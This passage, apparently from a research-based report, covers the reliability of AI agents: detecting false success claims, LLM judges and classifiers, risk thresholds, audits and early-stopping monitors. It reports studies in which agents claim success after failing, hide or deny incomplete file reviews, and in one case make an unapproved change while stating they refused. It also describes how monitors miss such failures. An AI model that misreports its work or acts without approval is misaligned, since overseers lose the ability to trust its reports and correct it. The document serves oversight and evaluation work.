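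A result can also pass a check when the agent has answered the wrong question. When Li and colleagues asked for certified pre-owned cars, the documentation mentioned only "used or new". The agents searched for "used" in all 23 attempts, and the server returned 21 plausible cars. The response matched the query, so only a comparison with the original request could have revealed the problem.

The best evidence on this limit comes from programming, where tests are the usual check. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) had seven agent systems write or repair security-sensitive code. They collected 1,030 valid runs and looked for code that passed the syntax and functional checks but was still insecure. Automated security tools flagged 252 cases, and manual review confirmed 170 of them.

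In 82 of the 170 cases, the agent left out a necessary protection. In 52 it introduced a new weakness, and in 36 it added a protection that an attacker could bypass. One agent had to fix a program that ran commands containing text from outside users. It limited the length of the text and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place. The tests used only harmless text, so the code passed.

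More reviewers of the same kind might not have helped. Most failures in multi-agent systems had passed through a reviewing agent, which rarely flagged the weakness. On 26 tasks, at least three of the seven systems produced the same type of weakness, so agreement between them would have been misleading. All seven used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, which may explain much of the overlap. The researchers chose tasks to find varied failures, so 170 in 1,030 is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice.

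Newer models produce such failures too. *PatchBench* (2026) examined 81 security fixes by GPT-5.6 Sol that stopped the original crash but failed wider tests. In 41 of them, the agent added an incomplete check near the symptom, often blocking only the exact path in the crash report. Better tests can expose some of these errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites work in which stronger tests rejected 19.71% of fixes that had previously passed, lowering the best system's score from 78.80% to 62.20%.

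A company should therefore record which checks a result passed, instead of just marking it as verified. A match between supplier 9's invoice count and its list would prove only that the database is internally consistent. If the database had lost 30 invoices, both figures would be 50. To detect the loss, the company would need another source, such as a statement from the supplier.

### Sending withheld results to a human

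In this view, whatever the harness withholds goes to a human. *VReAct* (2026), a pilot study of agents with built-in checks, found that every run with checks ended with a recorded reason, while no unchecked run ended in a refusal. The harness can therefore give the clerk a specific problem, such as "supplier 9's database reports 80 unpaid invoices, but the agent received 50", and still release the figures for suppliers whose records passed.

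The clerk's workload depends on how often the tools fail. In the example with faults in a quarter of tasks, 33 of 100 tasks end without an answer. Reviewing them at $5 each costs $165, while the 20 wrong answers that SilentGuard prevents would have cost $2,000 at $100 each. Both amounts fall when there are fewer faults. An exact check also needs no audited runs or calibrated probabilities to decide what to escalate.

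High-stakes actions may need human approval even if every check passes. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) recommends it for such decisions because blocking individual unsafe actions doesn't ensure that the whole task ends safely. The company could use the tiers from the second view for this.

Warnings from learned checks are harder to handle. In an audit, Panthi and Abdelfattah's checks flagged 79.6% of silent faults and 1.39% of sound results. The invoice agent makes 13 calls to read its data, so if false alarms are independent, about 17% of fault-free runs would have at least one. Whether a warning justifies a review depends on how common faults are. If one result in 100 is faulty, about 37% of warnings are correct, and a $5 review is clearly worthwhile when an error costs $100. If one in 1,000 is faulty, only about 5% are correct, and the review roughly breaks even.

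## Can a score detect a failure that looks like success?

The first view depends on a score that rates false successes as riskier than real ones. Under the fourth view, a company can't count on such a score and should test the result directly. Which view is right depends mostly on whether the log contains evidence against the agent's claim and whether the score uses that evidence.

### How often agents claim success falsely

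Advani studied 9,876 public runs of τ²-bench, the customer-service simulation, by agents from eight model families. The benchmark compares the final state of the database with the state the task required, so it can identify failures without relying on what the agent wrote. Advani sorted the 1,730 failed runs by their closing messages, counting "successfully" or "has been" as a sign of false success and "I cannot" or a transfer to a human as a sign of honest failure. This gave 616 false successes and 753 honest failures, and the rest were ambiguous. A human check agreed with 91.5% of the 200 labels it covered.

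False successes made up 45–48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can independently check the system's state. This suggests that a second party who can verify the work prevents many false claims, but Advani treats that as a hypothesis because telecom was the only domain with such a customer and had just 15 false successes. The share also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, the Qwen model often gave reasons why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

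Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in simulated e-mail, payment and shopping apps. These agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so the labels don't depend on wording. In 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status (75.8%), the agent had recorded "success". This rate may not apply to current agents, because the study used older models such as GPT-4o. It also covers only the two agent designs that sometimes admitted failure.

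Newer models still make false claims. In the file-review test by Smyth and colleagues, agents hid or denied the gap in between 59% (Claude Opus 5) and 96% (GPT-5.6 Luna) of their incomplete reviews. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

### Why the LLM judges failed

Advani asked five LLM judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, whether the agent had completed the task in about 95 false successes and 105 real ones from τ²-bench. The prompts included a checklist and an instruction to go through the run turn by turn. The highest AUROC for any combination of judge and prompt was 0.640, from Sonnet 4.5 when it did not see the agent's closing message. Giving Sonnet the full task specification, including the expected actions, did not help (0.632).

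The judges seem to have relied on how confident the agent sounded. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated runs with completion phrases 0.27 to 0.36 points closer to "completed" than runs with failure phrases. This helps a judge recognise failures the agent admits, but a false success and a real one can end with the same sentence. But closing messages can't be the whole explanation, because removing them raised the AUROC by less than 0.08 for four of the judges and lowered it slightly for DeepSeek-R1.

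On AppWorld, the best judge had an AUROC of 0.54, but this is weak evidence that the judges couldn't detect false successes. Every run in that test had failed, and the AUROC measured whether the judges rated false successes as more likely to have failed than honest failures. A perfect judge would have recognised every run as a failure and scored about 0.5.

### Trained classifiers

Simple classifiers did much better than the judges. These classifiers count the words and word pairs in a run and learn from labelled examples which ones indicate a false success. On τ²-bench tasks that were not in the training data, one had an AUROC of 0.83. On AppWorld, a classifier that used only the sequence of API calls reached 0.95. A typical sign of a false success there was a series of requests that only read data, followed by a report of success.

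The 0.95 measures how well the classifier separated false successes from honest failures. A company already knows about its honest failures, so it needs to find false successes among runs that appear to have worked. The AppWorld test included no real successes, so it did not measure how well the classifier can do this.

On τ²-bench, the best judge caught 13% of false successes by flagging a tenth of the runs, compared with 72% for the classifier, but these figures aren't comparable. The precision figures reported with them imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test and about 45% in the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge could catch only 22% of false successes by flagging a tenth of the runs. The AUROCs are a fairer comparison because they don't depend on how common false successes are.

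#### Did the classifier just learn the labelling rule?

Advani used the words of the closing message to label false successes, and the classifier reads the same words. It might therefore have learned to recognise the labelling rule instead of the failures. Advani tested this in three ways:

- Removing the classifier's 30 most important words and phrases lowered its AUROC by only 0.001.
- A classifier trained on everything except the closing message had an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.934 for one trained on the closing message alone.
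- On AppWorld, the labels and the API calls have no text in common.

The second test is the most convincing because a classifier that had learned only the labelling rule would have done much worse without the closing message. The third test is weaker because real successes were missing. The first test used a random split, so the same tasks could appear in both training and test data, and the classifier may have partly learned which tasks are difficult. When the training and test data share no tasks, its AUROC falls from 0.94 to 0.83.

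#### New models and new domains

The classifiers work well on models they were not trained on but poorly in a new domain. The table compares a linear classifier with one based on decision trees. "New domain" means leaving either the airline or the retail tasks out of training, then testing on the omitted tasks.

| τ²-bench test | Linear | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks | 0.849 | 0.825 |
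| New model family | 0.904 | 0.913 |
| New domain | 0.696 | 0.665 |
| New domain, 50 labelled examples per class | 0.788 | 0.512 |
| New domain, 100 labelled examples per class | 0.827 | 0.538 |

A hundred examples per class restored most of the linear classifier's performance, but the decision trees got worse, probably because they fitted the few new examples too closely. A company that starts using agents for invoices would therefore need its own labelled runs. If 6% of its runs are false successes, it would have to check about 1,700 runs to find 100.

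### Judges that compare claims with the log

Newer judges do much better than Advani's when they compare each claim with the log of what happened. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). GPT-6 Astra, given a plain question and access to the log, caught 59.7% of these claims, and 78.8% of its alarms were correct. Their own detector uses the same model to check each claim against the log, guided by a list of common kinds of false claim. It caught 87.0%, and 90.9% of its alarms were correct.

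The researchers' collection of false claims includes one by an agent that raised a search limit from 100 to 20,000 results and told the user that all findings would now appear. The project's code alone showed that the interface still requested only 100. But the researchers left out claims that they couldn't settle from the records, so their figures don't measure failures that leave no evidence.

Agents often have evidence that they have failed and don't use it. In *RUIBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots, Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed episodes and Codex in 70.9%. A fresh judge that saw only the final images the agent had already received recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. The judge for Codex used the same underlying model as Codex. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 72% of failed runs contained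 earlier evidence that contradicted the error, and that in 88% of those no agent acted on it. In the other 28% of failed runs, a judge that reads only the log may find no evidence of the error.

Judges also do well when the result is visible. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that the best judges were correct about 88% to 95% of the time on phone tasks, where screenshots show most of the outcome. It lists changes that don't appear on the screen as one source of error.

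A classifier can use the agent's internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) instead of the log. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three small open models that often couldn't get the files or sources they needed. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, compared with 0.72 to 0.84 for LLM judges. Companies that use closed models can't access these activations. The test may also make detection look easier than it is, because every successful run came from an environment where all the tools worked.

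#### A judge can seem to detect what it cannot see

To show that a judge detects failures, it must flag them more often than it flags correct runs. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted 300 faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. Four of the six types of fault left the agent's reply to the customer unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the original, correct runs just as often because it received the same text.

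When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. But it caught only 18% of the cases in which the agent had added an invented promise to the reply. A company should therefore test a judge on pairs of faulty and correct runs, and test separately whether it checks the final message.

In the invoice run, a judge that compares claims with the log should detect that "all 12 suppliers paid in full" conflicts with the timeout for supplier 7, but nothing in the log conflicts with the figure for supplier 9. Extra evidence can solve this problem, as it did when Dip and colleagues gave a judge the results of SilentGuard's queries and let the harness enforce its verdicts.

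### What a good detector leaves behind

Even a fairly good detector misses some false successes, and it produces many false alarms because false successes are a small share of all runs. Suppose 60 of 1,000 runs are false successes, close to the rate in Advani's τ²-bench data. A detector that catches 70% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other runs would catch 42 false successes, miss 18, and raise 94 false alarms.

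| | False successes | Other runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 42 | 94 | 136 |
| Not flagged | 18 | 846 | 864 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The reviews are worthwhile even though only 31% of the flags are correct. They cost $680 at $5 each, and they prevent $4,200 in losses if the clerk recognises all 42 false successes and each would have cost $100. False successes fall from 6% to 2.1% of the runs that go out without review.

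If only 6 of the 1,000 runs were false successes, the same detector would flag about 104 runs, four of which would be false successes. The reviews would cost about $520 and prevent about $420 in losses. A company can't tell whether a detector is worth using until it knows roughly how common false successes are.

Small differences in the false-alarm rate also matter. Mohammadi's step-by-step judge raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, but that result is consistent with a true rate as high as 3.6%. If 5% of runs are faulty, all of the judge's flags would be correct with a false-alarm rate of zero, but only 55% would be correct with a rate of 3.6%.

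When Advani's classifier flagged 20% of runs instead of 10%, it caught 89% of false successes, but only 31% of its flags were correct. The false successes it still missed were the ones it scored as most like real successes.

### How hidden failures loosen the threshold

Silent failures also affect the threshold, because conformal risk control counts the failures in a company's past runs and can count only those that someone has recorded. Suppose a company has 1,000 past runs, all with scores low enough for it to accept them. Its records show 20 failures, but another 40 were silent and count as successes. The formula gives

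(1 + 20) / (1,000 + 1) = 2.1%,

while the true rate is 60 in 1,000, or 6%. A company with a 5% limit would conclude that it is well below the limit when it is actually above it.

More data doesn't help. With 10,000 runs, 200 recorded failures and 400 hidden ones, the formula gives 2.0%. The mathematical guarantee still holds, but only for recorded failures. If the records contain a share d of the accepted failures, the true rate is roughly the recorded rate divided by d. Here d is one third, so a 5% limit on recorded failures would allow a true rate of about 15%.

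A stricter threshold lowers the true rate but can make the calculated rate even more misleading. Suppose the company escalates the 100 riskiest runs, which include all 20 recorded failures and 4 of the silent ones. The formula now gives 0.1%, but the company would still accept 36 failures in 1,000 runs (3.6%), about 36 times the calculated rate, compared with about three times before. A score that is good at finding visible problems removes the recorded failures first, so the accepted runs look almost perfect. A score trained on the same records also learns from silent failures as examples of success.

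Random labelling errors are much less dangerous. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, *SCOPE* (2026) and *IntroConformal* (2026), flipping some labels at random made the system more cautious. In *IntroConformal*, flipping 15% raised the share of withheld results from 25% to 77%. Most results are correct, so random flips create more apparent failures than they hide. In the example with 60 failures, flipping a tenth of the labels would hide 6 real failures and add 94 false ones, for a total of 148 apparent failures. Silent failures cause errors in only one direction, and *IntroConformal* warns that systematic errors could make the threshold too permissive.

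Records can also hide failures in which the agent reaches the right outcome by breaking a rule, for example by skipping a required policy check. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls this "corrupt success". Advani cites its finding that 27–78% of the successes reported on an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark involved such violations. Before setting a threshold, a company has to decide whether a correct payment without the required approval counts as a failure.

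### When only flagged runs are checked

Many companies check only the runs that they flag, so they miss any failures that the detector doesn't flag. In the example with 136 flagged runs, the clerks find 42 false successes and never learn about the other 18. The company's records show a recall of 100% (42 of 42), although the true recall is 70% (42 of 60).

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that when only positive results are verified, a test seems to find more of the sick patients than it does, and to clear fewer of the healthy ones. Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only for men whose PSA level is above a certain value, so researchers know little about how many men below it have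 cancer.

Statisticians call a closely related difficulty the selective labels problem. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) uses the example of credit scores, where a bank learns whether an applicant would default only if it grants the loan. With agents, the selection is reversed, because the company learns the outcomes of the runs it escalates rather than the ones it accepts. In both cases, a model trained on the known outcomes has to extrapolate to the rest. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) adds that nobody can measure human or machine accuracy on the cases without outcomes.

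A company can correct for the bias by also checking a random sample of the unflagged runs. If it checks a tenth of the 864, each failure in the sample stands for ten. Two failures would give an estimated recall of 42 / (42 + 20), or 68%, close to the true 70%. But the sample has about a 15% chance of containing none of the 18 missed failures, and the estimate would then be 100% again. The title of the PSA testing study says that such corrections are inadequate "when there are few false negatives".

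The sampled runs also need the same check as the flagged ones. If clerks compare flagged runs with the suppliers' statements but only read the logs of the sampled runs, they judge the two groups by different standards. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* calls this differential verification and notes that it can bias the results in either direction.

### Random audits of accepted runs

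Random audits of accepted runs can reveal how many failures the score has missed, and they don't require a good score. If n audits find no failures, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate among accepted runs is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is approximately 3/n when n is large. With 300 audits, the limit is about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding no failures in 300 runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

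| Audited runs | Failures found | Upper limit on the failure rate | Cost at $5 each | Cost at $50 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% | $300 | $3,000 |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | $1,500 | $15,000 |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% | $1,500 | $15,000 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | $15,000 | $150,000 |

The higher price is probably more realistic for incomplete results. A clerk can read a log for $5, but has to get a statement from supplier 9 to find its missing invoices. A company can spread the audits over several months, as long as the agent, its tools and the type of work don't change.

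These limits cover only failures the auditor can see. If the auditor recognises half of all failures, 300 clean audits support a limit of about 2%. If the auditor recognises only 5% of gaps like supplier 9's, the limit for such gaps is about 20%, and the audit is almost worthless for this purpose.

*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) shows how much an auditor can miss. The study covers 2,128 runs by nine models on simulated business software, and it used code to compare the complete database before and after each run. In one task, the agent had to wait for approval before making a change. Llama-3.3-70B made an unapproved change in 12 of 16 runs while stating that it had refused, so an auditor who read only the transcript would have considered those runs safe. Three other models caused damage in 20 runs of the same task, and the benchmark's own checker passed 18 of them because it looked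 only at the fields the task was about, and the damage was elsewhere.

Testing each type of task once before putting an agent into service can't replace random audits. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage in 5 of 32 runs of the approval task, so a single test would have missed the problem 84% of the time. It would take about 18 tests to bring that chance below 5%. Khurdi designed the tasks to provoke occasional damage, so the rates would be different in ordinary work, but none of the nine models caused damage in every run of any task.

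Audits can also provide correct labels for setting the threshold. For this, the company should sample from all runs, including those it would escalate. With 300 audited runs and a 5% limit, it can choose the most permissive threshold that would have accepted no more than 14 failures, as long as the auditors count silent failures too.

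## Can a score taken before the run ends predict the outcome?

Audits and detectors examine finished runs. By then, the invoice agent has put the payments in the bank's queue, so a company might prefer to act on a score at step 10 instead of waiting for step 15. Whether that early score is useful depends on how well the first ten steps predict the outcome.

### The case for stopping early

Stopping a bad run early saves the resources the remaining steps would use. It can also prevent harm if the agent hasn't yet done anything irreversible. Lin and colleagues point out that waiting gives more evidence about whether the agent needs help, but an irreversible action can remove options a human would have had.

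Errors also tend to come early. In ALFWorld, the simulated household, Lin and colleagues compared each step with an expert planner's route to the goal. In runs with an error, the first one came on average 35% of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and 20% for Llama-3.1-8B. The agents got back to where they had been before the error in about 60% of these runs, but only 10% of Qwen's runs and 8% of Llama's succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps the agents used to undo the error. The agents' stated confidence gave no early warning, averaging about 85% at the step where the first error occurred.

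The best evidence that early stopping can save money comes from programming. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models to predict from a run's last three steps whether it would eventually fail. Their monitor checked each run at step 5 and every three steps after that, and stopped it if the score reached a threshold. At step 5, the monitor had an AUROC of about 0.64 on runs by GPT-5.6 Luna. The table compares the cost per solved task with early stopping, including the cost of monitoring, to the cost per solved task when every run finishes. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro are sets of real software problems.

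| Tasks and agent | Change in cost per solved task | Successful runs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | −4.5% | 99.0% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.2% | 100% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | −24.2% | 72.2% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −30.6% | 91.6% |

In the third row, the monitor cut the cost per solved task by a quarter but stopped 28% of the runs that would have succeeded. That isn't worthwhile if an unsolved task costs the company much more than the computation does. Claude Opus 5, judging Sonnet's runs on Verified, ranked failures better than any other monitor in the study, but its checks were so expensive that the cost per solved task rose by 35%.

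### Confidence halfway through a research task

*Last Step Matters* tests whether an agent's own uncertainty can predict failure early. Five open-weight models searched the web to answer questions from BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find online), its Chinese counterpart and HLE. Each model attempted every question eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt, and stated its confidence at each step. The researchers also calculated four measures of uncertainty from token probabilities.

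At the end of a run, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal exceeded 0.60, and at 90% of the run all were still below 0.70. Using the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway AUROC only to 0.62. Classifiers that combined all five signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

In the main test, the researchers asked agents how likely the current step was to return useful information. This is a weakness, because an agent can expect a useful search result and still expect to fail. But early confidence was still a poor predictor when the researchers asked one model how likely its current path was to lead to the right answer.

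The paper also gives the average precision and recall of two confidence thresholds. Applied to 100 runs, of which 62 would fail and 38 would succeed, they give approximately these results:

| Rule | Failures stopped | Successes stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway, confidence below 80% | 38 of 62 | 18 of 38 |
| Halfway, confidence below 90% | 60 of 62 | 33 of 38 |
| At the end, confidence below 80% | 29 of 62 | 2 of 38 |
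| At the end, confidence below 90% | 47 of 62 | 6 of 38 |

Halfway through, the stricter rule would stop nearly everything, and the looser one would still stop almost half of the successful runs.

### Abandoned search directions

The paper's explanation is that agents often drop one line of search and start another, so their early confidence refers to work they later abandon. In one run, the agent had to name someone who was a headmaster from the 1940s to 1960s, taught a future Nobel laureate, and became an ambassador in the 1970s.

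| Step | What the agent did | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched for headmasters who became ambassadors | 70% |
| 2 | Reworded the search | 65% |
| 3 | Switched to headmasters whose student won a Nobel Prize | 60% |
| 4 | Combined the two searches | 55% |
| 5 | Opened the Wikipedia page on Francis L. Bartels | 85% |
| 6 | Searched for Nobel laureates from the school | 90% |
| 7 | Confirmed the answer, Bartels | 95% |

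A rule that stopped runs with confidence below 80% would have ended this one at step 1. Confidence was lowest just before the agent found the answer.

The researchers detected these switches by looking for phrases such as "try a different approach". They found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, 70% of runs on the Chinese version and 37% of HLE runs. These are probably underestimates, since the method missed about a quarter of the switches in a hand-labelled sample.

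Hard questions could cause both more switching and less informative confidence, so the researchers also divided GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs into three groups by difficulty. Across the groups, the AUROC of confidence was between 0.49 and 0.57 one step before the last switch, and between 0.74 and 0.82 five steps after it. But a company can't just wait for the last switch, because nobody knows at the time whether the agent will switch again.

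When GLM-5.1 monitored GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs for signs such as repeated failed searches, its scores predicted the outcome somewhat better than GLM-4.7's own confidence halfway through (AUROC 0.680 compared with 0.560), but worse at the end (0.806 compared with 0.933). This was a small experiment with one pair of models.

### Restarting after the end or intervening midway

*Last Step Matters* also compares two published ways of using confidence to improve an agent's answers. One made the agent pause and replan whenever its confidence fell below 80%. The other let the agent finish and, if its final confidence was below 90%, restarted the task with a note that the previous answer was probably wrong. With two models on all three benchmarks, restarting gave more accurate answers for a similar number of steps.

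Intervening midway can also ruin runs that would have succeeded. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, measured this by rerunning two agents from almost every step of 1,864 runs. Before each rerun, they inserted one of four kinds of help: a reflection, a critic's comments, an action chosen by a stronger model, or advice based on past failures. On AppWorld, help at a random step reduced the success rate of previously successful runs by up to 14 percentage points for Gemma-4-31B and up to 32 for Qwen3.6-35B. All four kinds of help did some harm. These figures don't include any failed runs that the help rescued.

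Li and colleagues improved results by intervening more selectively. They trained a monitor on the measured effect of helping at each step and limited the share of successful runs it could disturb. Scores rose by an average of 7.8 points on three benchmarks. The version that acted during the run gained 6.9 points, and the version that waited until the end and then went back to a chosen step gained 8.7. Part of the gain came from rerunning the agent. With that part subtracted, the version that acted during the run did not improve Qwen's results on AppWorld.

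Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a condition for when intervention raises the success rate. Let p be the agent's failure rate without intervention, r the share of failing runs that intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it spoils. Intervention helps when

p > d / (r + d).

In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, intervention rescued about 12% of the runs that would have failed and broke about 56% of those that would have succeeded, so it would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time, and intervention raised its success rate by 2.8 percentage points in the full test. On questions from HotpotQA, the same monitor reduced another model's success rate by about 26 percentage points, despite its overall AUROC of 0.94. Acting on an accurate prediction can therefore still do harm if interruptions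 make the agent fail tasks it would have completed.

These studies measured the effect of changing what the agent does next. A clerk who holds a payment, checks it and lets the agent continue without correcting it should cause far fewer runs to fail. The results are therefore a stronger argument against correcting agents midway than against pausing them for a human decision.

### Calibration at different points in a run

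Even if confidence scores taken midway rank runs usefully, the same score can correspond to different chances of success at different steps. Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step for the probability that the whole task would succeed, then subtracted the actual success rate of the runs that reached that step. A positive difference means the agent was overconfident.

| Task and model | Gap early in the run | Gap late in the run |
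|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | −9.6 points | +28.6 points |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.5 points | +60.8 points |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | −11.7 points | +42.0 points |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | +30.1 points | +83.2 points |

The late figure for Gemini comes from only 13 steps, but overconfidence increased in all four cases. In ALFWorld, successful runs tend to finish early, so most runs still going after 40 steps will fail. The agents' forecasts didn't fall enough to reflect this. A single threshold for all steps would therefore let through too many failing runs late in a run. An average over all steps can hide this overconfidence when early underconfidence offsets it, as with the two Qwen models.

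In ALFWorld, the number of steps taken so far predicted the outcome better than stated confidence did. The step count had an AUROC of 0.755 for Qwen and 0.768 for Llama, compared with 0.533 and 0.293 for confidence. But on HotpotQA with Gemini, where most runs were about equally short, the step count was useless and confidence ranked runs better. A company that wants to use a midway score should first check whether the score predicts outcomes better than the step count does.

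These findings are consistent with the AUROC of 0.85 in *Last Step Matters*, which applies to the last step of a run, when the agent has settled on an answer. At a late step in ALFWorld, the agent is often still working on the task.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

A midway score can also look good because it reflects how hard the task is. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved the first nine times and the second once. A predictor that gives every run of the first task a risk of 0.1 and every run of the second a risk of 0.9 has an AUROC of 0.90, although it uses no information from the runs. Among runs of the same task, its AUROC is 0.50.

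When the researchers compared runs of the same task by the same model, early monitors had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55. In replays with a fixed token budget, stopping runs early became worthwhile at an AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93. The savings in *StopLoss* are compatible with these results because that test gave each agent one attempt per task. Its monitor could save money by stopping work on hard tasks, even if it couldn't predict which attempt at a task would fail.

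*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) describes a method for stopping programming runs that seem likely to fail and passing their partial progress to a new attempt. According to Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, including pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task in the training data helps separate the effects of the run from those of the task. They report that the method reduced token use by 15% to 20% while wrongly stopping 5% of successful runs.

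Sending hard tasks to a human can still make sense. But if a score mainly reflects task difficulty, the company can make that decision before the run starts and save the cost of monitoring.

### Tasks with side effects

Mistakes in web research are unusually easy to recover from, because an agent can abandon a search without consequences. Commands that change files are harder to undo, so early steps might predict the outcome better in tasks that use them. *Last Step Matters* tests this on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

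| Model | Research, halfway | Research, end | Command line, halfway | Command line, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.583 | 0.855 | 0.655 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.585 | 0.851 | 0.781 | 0.866 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.594 | 0.852 | 0.717 | 0.789 |

The AUROC of midway confidence was higher on the command-line tasks for all three models. Agents also changed direction less often on these tasks, in 50% of runs compared with 87% on BrowseComp, which fits the paper's explanation. But early confidence isn't always useful when actions change the environment. Household actions in ALFWorld do this too, and stated confidence was a poor predictor there, although the two models were much smaller.

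The invoice run mixes both kinds of task. Steps 1 to 14 only read and add up data, so the agent can repeat them safely. Restarting is therefore reasonable if confidence is low at step 14, but not after step 15. The agent also follows a list of suppliers instead of searching for a lead, so it has less reason to change direction. Its early confidence may be steadier than a research agent's, though none of these tests covers that kind of task.

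### The problem of repeated looks

A company that checks a run at every step also gets more false alarms. Suppose each check has a 5% chance of wrongly stopping a good run. With 20 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

Successive checks of one run are usually related, so the true figure is probably lower, but it can still be far above 5%. A simple solution is to limit each check to a false-alarm rate of 0.25%. The total then can't exceed 5%, whether or not the checks are independent. But each check will miss more failures, and the company must decide in advance how many checks to make.

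In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a monitor that reads the model's internal activations to stop runs that are likely to fail. They divide the allowance for stopping successful runs by mistake among the early rounds, according to where it saves the most computation. With a target of keeping 90% of successful runs, the monitor saved 1.5 to 8.8 times more computation than the best single check.

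Liang and colleagues instead take the highest score that each successful past run reached at any check, and set the threshold so that at most 5% of these runs would have crossed it. A single crossing stops a run, so using the highest score accounts for repeated checks. For GPT-5.6 Luna, they set the threshold on a separate collection of programming tasks, and it stopped 1% of successful runs on Verified but 28% on Pro. As with conformal risk control, a threshold set on past runs can fail when new runs differ from them.

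### An alarm that allows any number of looks

Opoku and Banahene propose an "anytime" alarm, which a company can check as often as it likes while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm within a fixed limit. It works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and, before each check, bets that the agent fails more often than the company allows. As long as the agent fails no more often than that, the gambler makes no profit on average.

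Under these conditions, the chance of the gambler's money ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, a result known as Ville's inequality. If the chance were 10%, a gambler who stopped at $20 would end up with at least $2 on average, but fair bets can't turn $1 into more than $1 on average. The company can therefore raise an alarm at $20 and keep the total false-alarm rate at or below 5%, however many checks it makes.

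In the formula, the gambler's money after several checks is the product of one factor per check:

M = ∏ exp(η(R − α) − ψ).

Here R is 1 if a check fails and 0 if it passes, α is the acceptable failure rate, η is the size of the bet, and ψ is a correction that keeps the bet from being profitable on average. The alarm goes off when M reaches 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. If α is 5%, one possible bet multiplies M by 4.8 after a failure and by 0.8 after a pass. This is fair because 0.05 × 4.8 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 1. If the first two checks fail, M is 23.04, which is above the alarm threshold of 20 for a δ of 5%.

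The guarantee covers false alarms but doesn't ensure that the alarm catches a bad run. It also requires R to be an actual failure, so an agent's stated doubt doesn't qualify. A company rarely knows during a run whether a step has failed, unless code can test it. Opoku and Banahene prove the guarantee, but their experiments don't test the alarm separately from the rest of their method.

The alarm would also be too slow for the invoice run. After seven passed checks, M is 0.21. The timeout for supplier 7 at step 8 raises it only to 1.01, far below the 20 needed for an alarm. Supplier 9's incomplete response at step 10 looks like a pass and would lower M again. The alarm is better suited to detecting that the agent has become less reliable over many runs, with M updated once after each audited run.

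### What should stop a run early

Under the tiers described earlier, the payments at step 15 can require a human decision whatever the score. The harness can let the agent finish its read-only work first, since an extra query usually does little harm compared with a wrong payment.

This also gives the company a better time to ask how confident the agent is. The harness can treat steps 1 to 14 as a complete task and ask the agent at step 14 how likely its total is to be right. By then the agent has settled on a result, as it would have at the end of a research run, but has not yet paid anyone. The studies above did not test this arrangement, so the company would have to measure how well the answer predicts errors on its own runs.

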